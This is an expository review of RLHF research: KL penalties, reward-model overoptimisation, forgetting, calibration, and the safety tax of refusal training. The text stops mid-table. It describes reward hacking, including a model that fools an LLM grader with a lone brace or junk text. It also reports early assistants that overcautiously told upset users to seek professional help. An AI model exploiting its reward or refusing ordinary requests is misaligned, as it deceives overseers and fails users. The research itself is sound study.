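A fairness constraint can correct for biased data if someone knows roughly how the data are biased. In RLHF, the reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it scores some answers too high and others too low, and developers usually don't know which. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which limits movement away from the starting model in any direction. Most RLHF implementations still use one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

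### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer x to some prompt, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x)] − b × KL(π, π₀)

where E is an average over the trained model's answers and b sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave.

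The best possible model under this objective, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(x) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

b log Z − b × KL(π, π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

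The solution has the form of a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/b) is the evidence that multiplies it. This prior pulls the model toward what it learned earlier, whereas a ridge penalty, which is also a prior, pulls coefficients toward zero. The result is older than RLHF, and researchers still rely on it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to work on control as a form of inference.

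Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than all the others. With b = 1, the answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e, or 0.27, against 0.9 for everything else, so its probability rises to 23%. With b = 0.25, its weight becomes 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and its probability rises to 86%.

| Penalty b | Probability of the answer | KL divergence from the start |
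|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 2.30 |

If the reward model scores the answer correctly, the weaker penalty is better. But if the answer's true quality is 1 lower than that of the others, perhaps because it is a fluent mistake, average quality falls by 0.13 with b = 1 and by 0.76 with b = 0.25.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. Without the penalty, the model that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They see the penalty as part of the goal, not just a safeguard, but concede that the Bayesian reading gives little guidance on choosing b.

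### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves further from its starting point. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller ones. They tracked the gold model's score but did not train on it.

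The smaller reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

They tried two ways of optimising: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

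On the reinforcement learning curve, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to its starting level when d is e times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so their size mattered less than one might expect.

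Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in score, so quality would keep rising with the score.

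Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which they had left out of all their other reinforcement learning runs. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the model settle closer to its starting point, which stopping the training early would also have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and their algorithm already limited how much the model could change in one step.

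Staying close to the starting point clearly helped, but there was no sign that the penalty was a better way to do it than early stopping. With either method, the developer must decide how far the model can move, and outside an experiment there is no gold score to guide that decision. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people and may share some errors with the smaller models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives some reassurance on this point, because it found that the same reinforcement learning curve fitted GPT-4's judgments of models trained directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

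A more recent paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), suggests that the penalty works better when its reference is periodically reset to the current model than when it stays fixed. In theory, resetting is equivalent to weakening the penalty. After two full rounds, the solution is π₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) exp(r(x)/b), up to a constant, which is what a penalty of b/2 toward the original model would give. In practice, resetting produced higher gold scores than a fixed penalty, a weaker one, or one lowered on the matching schedule. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the model near a region where the reward model has proved reliable, while a weaker penalty lets it move away from it.

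### Rare, extreme errors

A KL penalty discourages large changes in probability, but a small change can still do a lot of harm if the reward model makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens by treating the reward as true quality plus an error and asking how often the error is very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

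For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². About one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 or more. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08, about the same as the move from 10% to 23% in the earlier example. About one answer in a trillion has an error of a million or more. A model that gives those answers once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.00015. Almost all its answers are as good or bad as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes, with no gain in true quality.

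If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true quality of the best model rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice. The falling gold scores of 2022 support this, because independent, light-tailed errors should not have produced them.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers generated by a chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that would exploit one of the reward models. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. These reward models therefore offered no way to get a large reward at a small KL divergence, although later ones might.

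The theorem shows that bad models exist within a small KL divergence of the starting model, but it doesn't show that training will find them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. If the starting model almost never exploits the reward and the KL divergence stays small, the trained model will rarely exploit it either. But the heavy-tailed example shows that even rare exploitation may be enough to matter. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They also note that a reward with an upper limit avoids the problem.

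### Forgetting

A model that moves away from its starting point can also lose skills that the new training doesn't measure. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and safety data can cause it just as other training data can. In 2025, two groups independently found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT, but they gave different explanations.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared SFT with reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests fell substantially with SFT but barely changed with reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty.

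Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model has moved, as measured by the KL divergence on the new task. If this is right, it is useful, because a developer can measure that divergence without listing every old skill. To test the explanation, they used a small network trained to classify pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For the second task, the network output a digit, and any digit that was even or odd as required counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Across all training methods, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

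Two equally accurate models can be at very different distances from the starting model. In the digit task, suppose that when shown a 4, the starting network names each of the five even digits 12% of the time and an odd digit the other 40%. The closest perfect solution names each even digit 20% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the start. A network trained by SFT to answer 0 for every even digit is also always right, but its KL divergence is 2.12. Reinforcement learning tends toward the closer solution because it reinforces whichever correct answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it reaches the closest one under idealised conditions, which neural networks do not generally meet.

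Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, emphasise where the training data come from. On-policy data are answers the model generates during training. Their experiments covered Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the table shows results for the largest Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means the other skills improved slightly.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss on other tasks |
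|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty barely changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama models trained on following instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also preserved old skills well. SFT on correct answers the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and still reached its usual accuracy on the new task.

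The two explanations overlap, since in Shenfeld and colleagues' account on-policy training keeps the KL divergence small. They lead to different predictions when training data are off-policy but close to what the model would have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this case by calculating the closest perfect solution and using SFT to teach it to their small network, which forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that on-policy data are not essential, at least for a small network on a task simple enough to solve exactly.

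The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker for language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. When their smallest Llama model trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a KL divergence of 39 and a 34.6-point drop in performance, while SFT on a larger model's answers produced a larger divergence of 48 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and pooling different models and tasks may have weakened the correlation. KL divergence still seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting in language models, but it doesn't always predict which model will forget more.

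Their result on removing the penalty does not contradict the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also trained without one. If reinforcement learning already keeps a model close to its starting point, a penalty has little further effect.

A third possibility is that the learning rate, the size of each training step, matters more than either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports this for distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities. The finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because a reward gives a model much less detailed feedback than distillation does. Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

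### Rewards that a program can check

Since 2025, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. These models train largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so a program can supply the reward. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used training method, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't. The paper argues that the penalty is an unnecessary restriction because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Lambert adds that these rewards are harder to over-optimise, and names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained without the penalty.

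When the reward is accurate, the penalty makes the model perform worse. If the answer that started at 10% in the earlier example is the correct solution to a problem, the best model with b = 1 still gets the problem wrong 77% of the time, while the best model without the penalty always gets it right. A checkable reward also has an upper limit, so it cannot have the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about.

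*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what happens with a right-or-wrong reward as the penalty weakens toward zero. The solution approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores just as well, so nothing in the objective favors the more varied model. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem suggests that on-policy training may favor that model anyway. Similarly, in regression with more parameters than data, the best explicit penalty can be zero because the method already restricts the solution.

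But this implicit restriction is not always enough. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long training runs because it stabilises them and preserves variety in the answers. Over time the penalty began to outweigh the reward and learning slowed, so the developers periodically reset the reference model, which also later worked in RLHF.

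Training on checkable answers also requires a reliable checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares fixed rules for marking mathematics with language models that judge the answers. The rules sometimes reject correct answers written in an unusual form, which a language model can recognise. But a model in training learned to fool one of these judges with a single opening brace or a long run of meaningless text. The rules did not break down in this way. A developer who replaces them with a learned judge is again optimising an imperfect reward model, and has the same reason as in RLHF to limit how far the model moves from its starting point.

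## The first assistants trained with human feedback

The first chat assistants came before training on checkable answers was common, so developers trained them mainly on human preferences. From 2021 onward, some developers also measured how this training affected the models' other abilities. Their results disagree, partly because they started from different models and used different tests.

### A prompt in place of training

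Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early measurement without RLHF in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put a long prompt before the user's text, with 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt did not change the model's parameters, but it acted as a soft restriction by making answers in the assistant's manner more likely. They also used a method they called context distillation, which trained models to give the same probabilities without the prompt as they had given with it.

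The experiments compared seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt and context distillation each lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size. Changing the format of the questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

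Askell and colleagues suspected that the prompt confused the smaller models. They also warned that stronger methods might cost more than a prompt.

### Gains for large models, losses for small ones

A few months later the same company tried RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help and picked the better answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons then scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

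The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science, common sense and trivia. When the models had to answer without seeing any examples, RLHF improved the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models on every benchmark except TriviaQA. It made the small models worse, and Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no."

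Size may not be the only reason. Nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained to score.

The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger ones did so more easily. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points in the smallest model but only 1.5 points in the largest. Adding data on summary quality caused no such conflict, so having two things to learn was not enough to explain the problem.

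The conflict also showed up in the assistants. Some early versions responded to any displeasure from users by telling them to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. A refusal is easy to learn, and because the workers marked only the worse answer to a harmful request, the data never showed what a very good answer looked like. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

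### InstructGPT and the benchmarks that fell

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to imitate answers written by contractors and then applied RLHF. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original by a wide margin. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which had 175 billion.

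Several benchmark scores fell, however. The table shows scores for the 175-billion models, which saw a few solved examples before each question.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
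| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows models that kept training on ordinary text during RLHF, with eight passages from GPT-3's original training data for every answer they generated. This recovered most of the losses and hardly affected the contractors' preferences. It worked less well on prompts without solved examples, where the DROP score still fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

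When Ouyang and colleagues instead raised the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength in the smallest model, the reward fell sharply, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not recover. This is probably because the penalty measures change only on the prompts used in RLHF. Few of those prompts resembled the benchmarks, so a model could change little on the prompts and still get worse at translation.

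The HellaSwag scores in the table give an alignment tax of 3.2 points with ordinary RLHF and −2.9 points with the added text. But the second model also had more training in predicting text, which is close to what HellaSwag tests, so the human feedback may not have caused the improvement.

HellaSwag was also among the benchmarks on which Anthropic's large models improved. GPT-3 was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model, yet its score fell with ordinary RLHF, so size alone does not determine whether RLHF improves performance. The test format may also matter. Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in multiple-choice questions, which they found helps large models and hurts small ones, while Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave each possible ending.

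Some of the other losses may reflect style more than ability. SQuAD and DROP give partial credit for the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model gives a correct five-word answer that includes those three words, it scores 0.75 instead of 1.

### Averaging the weights

Another way to reduce the tax is to undo part of the training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took the weights of a model before and after RLHF and averaged them:

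averaged weights = (1 − a) × weights before + a × weights after

This shrinks the change toward zero by a fixed factor, much as reporting X/2 shrinks a measurement.

The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured lost ability against a model that had already learned to follow instructions, a fairer baseline than a raw pre-trained one. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores improved at first and then fell. Weight averaging gave a better compromise between reward and retained ability than almost every alternative tested, including stopping early and penalising changes in the weights.

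Averaging only the first third of the model's layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers' explanation is that early layers handle basic features of language that all the tasks share, and that averaging two versions of these layers gives the model a more varied set of features.

They then chose a different value of a for each third of the model, with an average of 0.2, and tried this on Zephyr-7B, a publicly available chat model. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second model, the win rate rose by only 0.2 points.

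The gains were small, but they came on both sides of the supposed trade-off. Limiting how much the training could change the model made it slightly better at what the training was meant to teach. But the restriction was on the alignment training itself, so this is not an example of a safety constraint making a model more capable.

### New skill or existing skill?

A pre-trained model may be able to produce the right answer and still do badly on a test. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which, with only pre-training, correctly continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It then went on to produce text about Florida's governor, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. RLHF trains a model to answer the question and stop, which can raise its score without adding knowledge.

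One way to check for this is to help the model without RLHF with the format. When Bai and colleagues showed both versions of their large models a few solved examples, most of RLHF's advantage disappeared. RLHF also raised the large models' scores on a programming test, although the feedback included hardly any code. But a prompt in which the assistant introduced each function by saying it had already tested it did slightly better than RLHF.

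Giving GPT-3 a good prompt also reduced InstructGPT's advantage. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a much stronger model before and after RLHF. Across a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. GPT-4's RLHF included training to refuse dangerous requests, so the small change in the average reflects the combined effect of that training and the rest of RLHF. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's truthfulness as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions.

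Developers now usually teach instruction-following with SFT before RLHF. Lambert wrote in November 2026 that RLHF mostly affects a model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

### Helpful-only models

Even if RLHF did improve a model's skill, that would not show that safety training had caused the gain. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so the model's gains and losses are weak evidence about the effects of a constraint against causing harm.

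Bai and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training one assistant on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and another on helpfulness data alone. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the second assistant.

A second comparison pointed the other way. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to produce high-quality answers and asked crowdworkers to rank them against the two assistants' answers. The workers preferred the answers from the assistant trained on both kinds of data to the writers' answers 56% of the time, and those from the helpful-only assistant 51%. Bai and colleagues gave this result little weight because the writers' prompts were easy and unlike the conversations the workers usually had. They thought that the tension is real and that caution probably reduces performance somewhat. The first comparison supports them, but both tests measured which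 answers people liked, and a model can be less pleasant to use without being worse at algebra or programming.

A helpful-only model is also not always a simple control. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes how the company made one from GPT-4o. The developers removed safety-related requests and refusals from the fine-tuning data, then used a reward model to train the model to answer every request. If this model and the safety-trained one scored differently on a benchmark, the cause could be the missing safety training or the extra training to comply. The paper compared the two models' behavior but not their capabilities, and found that both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree after further training on incorrect answers.

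Some newer evidence suggests that harmlessness data can improve a skill. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Those trained on helpfulness data did better on standard helpfulness tests and at recognising when a request deserved an answer. But those trained on harmlessness data did better on tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction-following, and on tests with answers that look helpful but are misleading or poor.

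A plausible explanation is that training a reward model to detect harm makes it less likely to give high scores to answers that only seem good. But the result is about models that judge answers, and an assistant trained with such a judge would not necessarily become more capable. The result also comes from comparing harmlessness data with helpfulness data, not from adding harmlessness data to a model already trained on helpfulness data.

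### Calibration

Benchmark averages can also miss a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-3.5 gave its chosen answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, the answer was right only 55% of the time. GPT-4's answers at that confidence were right 93% of the time.

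OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of a multiple-choice benchmark and found that it was highly calibrated after pre-training but much less so after the later training. The tax formula gives −0.3 points when applied to the exam scores, but it does not account for this drop in calibration.

The solution to the RLHF objective shows how training can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a pre-trained model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that these are also the chances of each being right. If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B and the penalty b is 0.25, training raises the probability of A to 99%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model has become badly overconfident. But if the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, because it gives A more often. It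 has learned nothing new about the questions.

Later work suggests that the problem is common. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports overconfidence across different models and methods of preference training, with some models putting nearly all their probability on one option whether or not it was correct. Further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field greatly reduced their confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. A developer can therefore repair at least some of the damage after RLHF.

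Many developers may have little reason to keep their models calibrated. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration even when accuracy improves, partly because of how benchmarks are usually scored. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer instead lost a quarter of a point, the expected score from guessing would be zero at 20% confidence and negative below that.

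## Safety training of reasoning models

Unlike the first assistants, which answered immediately, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It learns to do this mainly through training on mathematics, science and programming problems. That training tends to weaken the model's refusals, so developers follow it with more safety training. In early 2025, two papers disagreed about how this additional safety training affects the model's reasoning.

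*SafeChain* (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name, in which a model reasons at length about each request before answering or refusing it. The paper concluded that training on this dataset makes reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues note in *Safety Tax* (2025) that some reasoning scores even rose. But when they trained a larger model on part of the dataset, all its reasoning scores fell.

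### Long refusals and short ones

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary chat model. They used supervised fine-tuning to train it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, taken from one of two datasets. The SafeChain sample had long, varied reasoning before each refusal. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, each refusal was short and followed the same thought, "I should not answer this question!"

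The researchers tested reasoning on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME (an American high-school mathematics competition), on graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, and on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500. To test safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
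|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain data | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal data | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 7.1 points with SafeChain data and by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal data, a loss called the alignment tax. After training on DirectRefusal, the model was worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain reduced reasoning less, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers.

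Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more reasoning models. One, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost 15.2 points after training on DirectRefusal but only 1.0 point, or two questions out of 198, after training on SafeChain. The SafeChain examples came from another DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage if it resembles what the model would write itself.

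The two papers used different training data. The full SafeChain dataset has 40,000 examples and includes harmless requests with ordinary answers, partly to preserve general ability. Huang and colleagues used only harmful requests. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, later trained nine models on the full dataset, and average reasoning scores fell in seven of them. For DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the two sizes that *SafeChain* covers, the average changed by −0.2 and +0.1 points, with some scores rising and others falling. Both papers may therefore have been right about the models they tested. But the dataset suited most of the other models poorly. The smallest of them lost 5.1 points, and the share of harmful answers on one safety test rose from 4% to 39% for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

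### Rewriting the refusals

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion about resemblance directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, to restate the reasoning and the refusal in each training example in its own words. They trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the task, they used the original instead.

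The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks. Before safety training it was 57.8%.

| Safety data | Original wording | Rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

The share of safe responses rose from 38% to at least 96% in all six cases. With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to safety training and lowered the share of safe responses by only three percentage points. On the 32-billion-parameter model, refusal training lowered the average score from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting brought it back up to 60.1%.

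When Xie and colleagues then added more of the original DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its earlier ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In another experiment, they kept the total at 600 examples and varied the share that were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% with only rewritten ones. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, which scored 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. If so, results can differ widely between training runs.

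But rewriting the examples changes their reasoning as well as their wording. DirectRefusal teaches the model to stop thinking after one sentence, and every R1-ACT example follows the same three steps. When a model restates these examples in its own words, the reasoning becomes more varied. Rewriting STAR-1, which already had long, varied reasoning, gained only 3.4 points. So the damage could come from learning to skip reasoning, and not only from unfamiliar text.

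Lee and colleagues have evidence that unfamiliar data and missing reasoning can each do serious damage. They trained models on refusals the models had written themselves, first with the reasoning included and then with it removed. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy was 77.2% with the reasoning and 57.8% without it. Since the model had written the refusals in both cases, unfamiliar text cannot explain the gap. In another experiment, they trained two models of similar size from different families on each other's data, including the reasoning. The Qwen3 model lost 22.6 points from training on the DeepSeek model's refusals and answers.

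### Training on the model's own refusals

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, has the model write its own refusals, so it doesn't need an existing set to rewrite. Before each harmful request, the researchers add a statement that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse it. The model then reasons its way to a refusal. It answers harmless requests as usual. A separate safety model discards any unsafe responses, and the researchers train the original model on the rest, with the added text removed. Training changes only a small set of parameters added to the model.

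They also explain why a model's own responses should do little damage. Suppose a share α of the model's possible responses to a request would pass the safety filter. Any model that gives only passing responses must then have a KL divergence from the original of at least

−log α

Only one model reaches this minimum: the original with its failing responses removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. As the KL penalty weakens toward zero, a right-or-wrong reward gives the same solution. The minimum is 0.69 if half of the original's responses pass and 0.01 if 99% pass. Responses from another model are almost always further from the original. On harmful requests, ThinkSafe only approximates the minimum because the added instruction changes the relative probabilities.

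For harmless requests, the filter rejected 0.6% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers. A model that learned the remaining answers perfectly would therefore differ in accuracy from the original by at most 0.6 percentage points on these requests. The theory predicts almost no loss of accuracy from safety training and gives no reason to expect a gain.

The results roughly match the prediction. Across nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the average reasoning score rose in five and fell in four, with a mean change of +0.8 points. Most of the models also gave far fewer harmful answers.

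Three of the gains were larger than two points. The 2.3-point gain for Qwen3-8B is probably due to a bad measurement of the starting model. Its GPQA score before safety training was 50.7, lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's, and every kind of safety training that Lee and colleagues tried appeared to raise it by at least seven points. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) measured 59.5 for the same model in *Beyond SFT*. Using that starting score reduces the gain in the average to 0.1 points.

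The 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points, partly because its score on grade-school arithmetic rose from 84.7 to 88.1. Scores on that test may partly reflect whether a model states its answer in the required form, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 87.8, below the 14-billion-parameter model's 92.6.

The largest gain, 3.5 points for the smallest DeepSeek model, is harder to dismiss. It may have occurred because Lee and colleagues generated the training data with settings that favor the model's more likely words. Training on such data makes those words even more likely, which can raise accuracy without adding knowledge, as RLHF can when it makes a model overconfident. Training a copy of the model only on its own answers to harmless requests would show whether the refusals contributed anything.

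### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

ThinkSafe generates its data once, before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new responses as it changes. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and Jia and colleagues tested whether the same holds for safety training. They used the harmful requests from STAR-1 but not its answers. A general-purpose reward model scored the responses, and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. For comparison, they trained the same models with SFT on the STAR-1 answers.

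| Model | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, start | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 | 26% |
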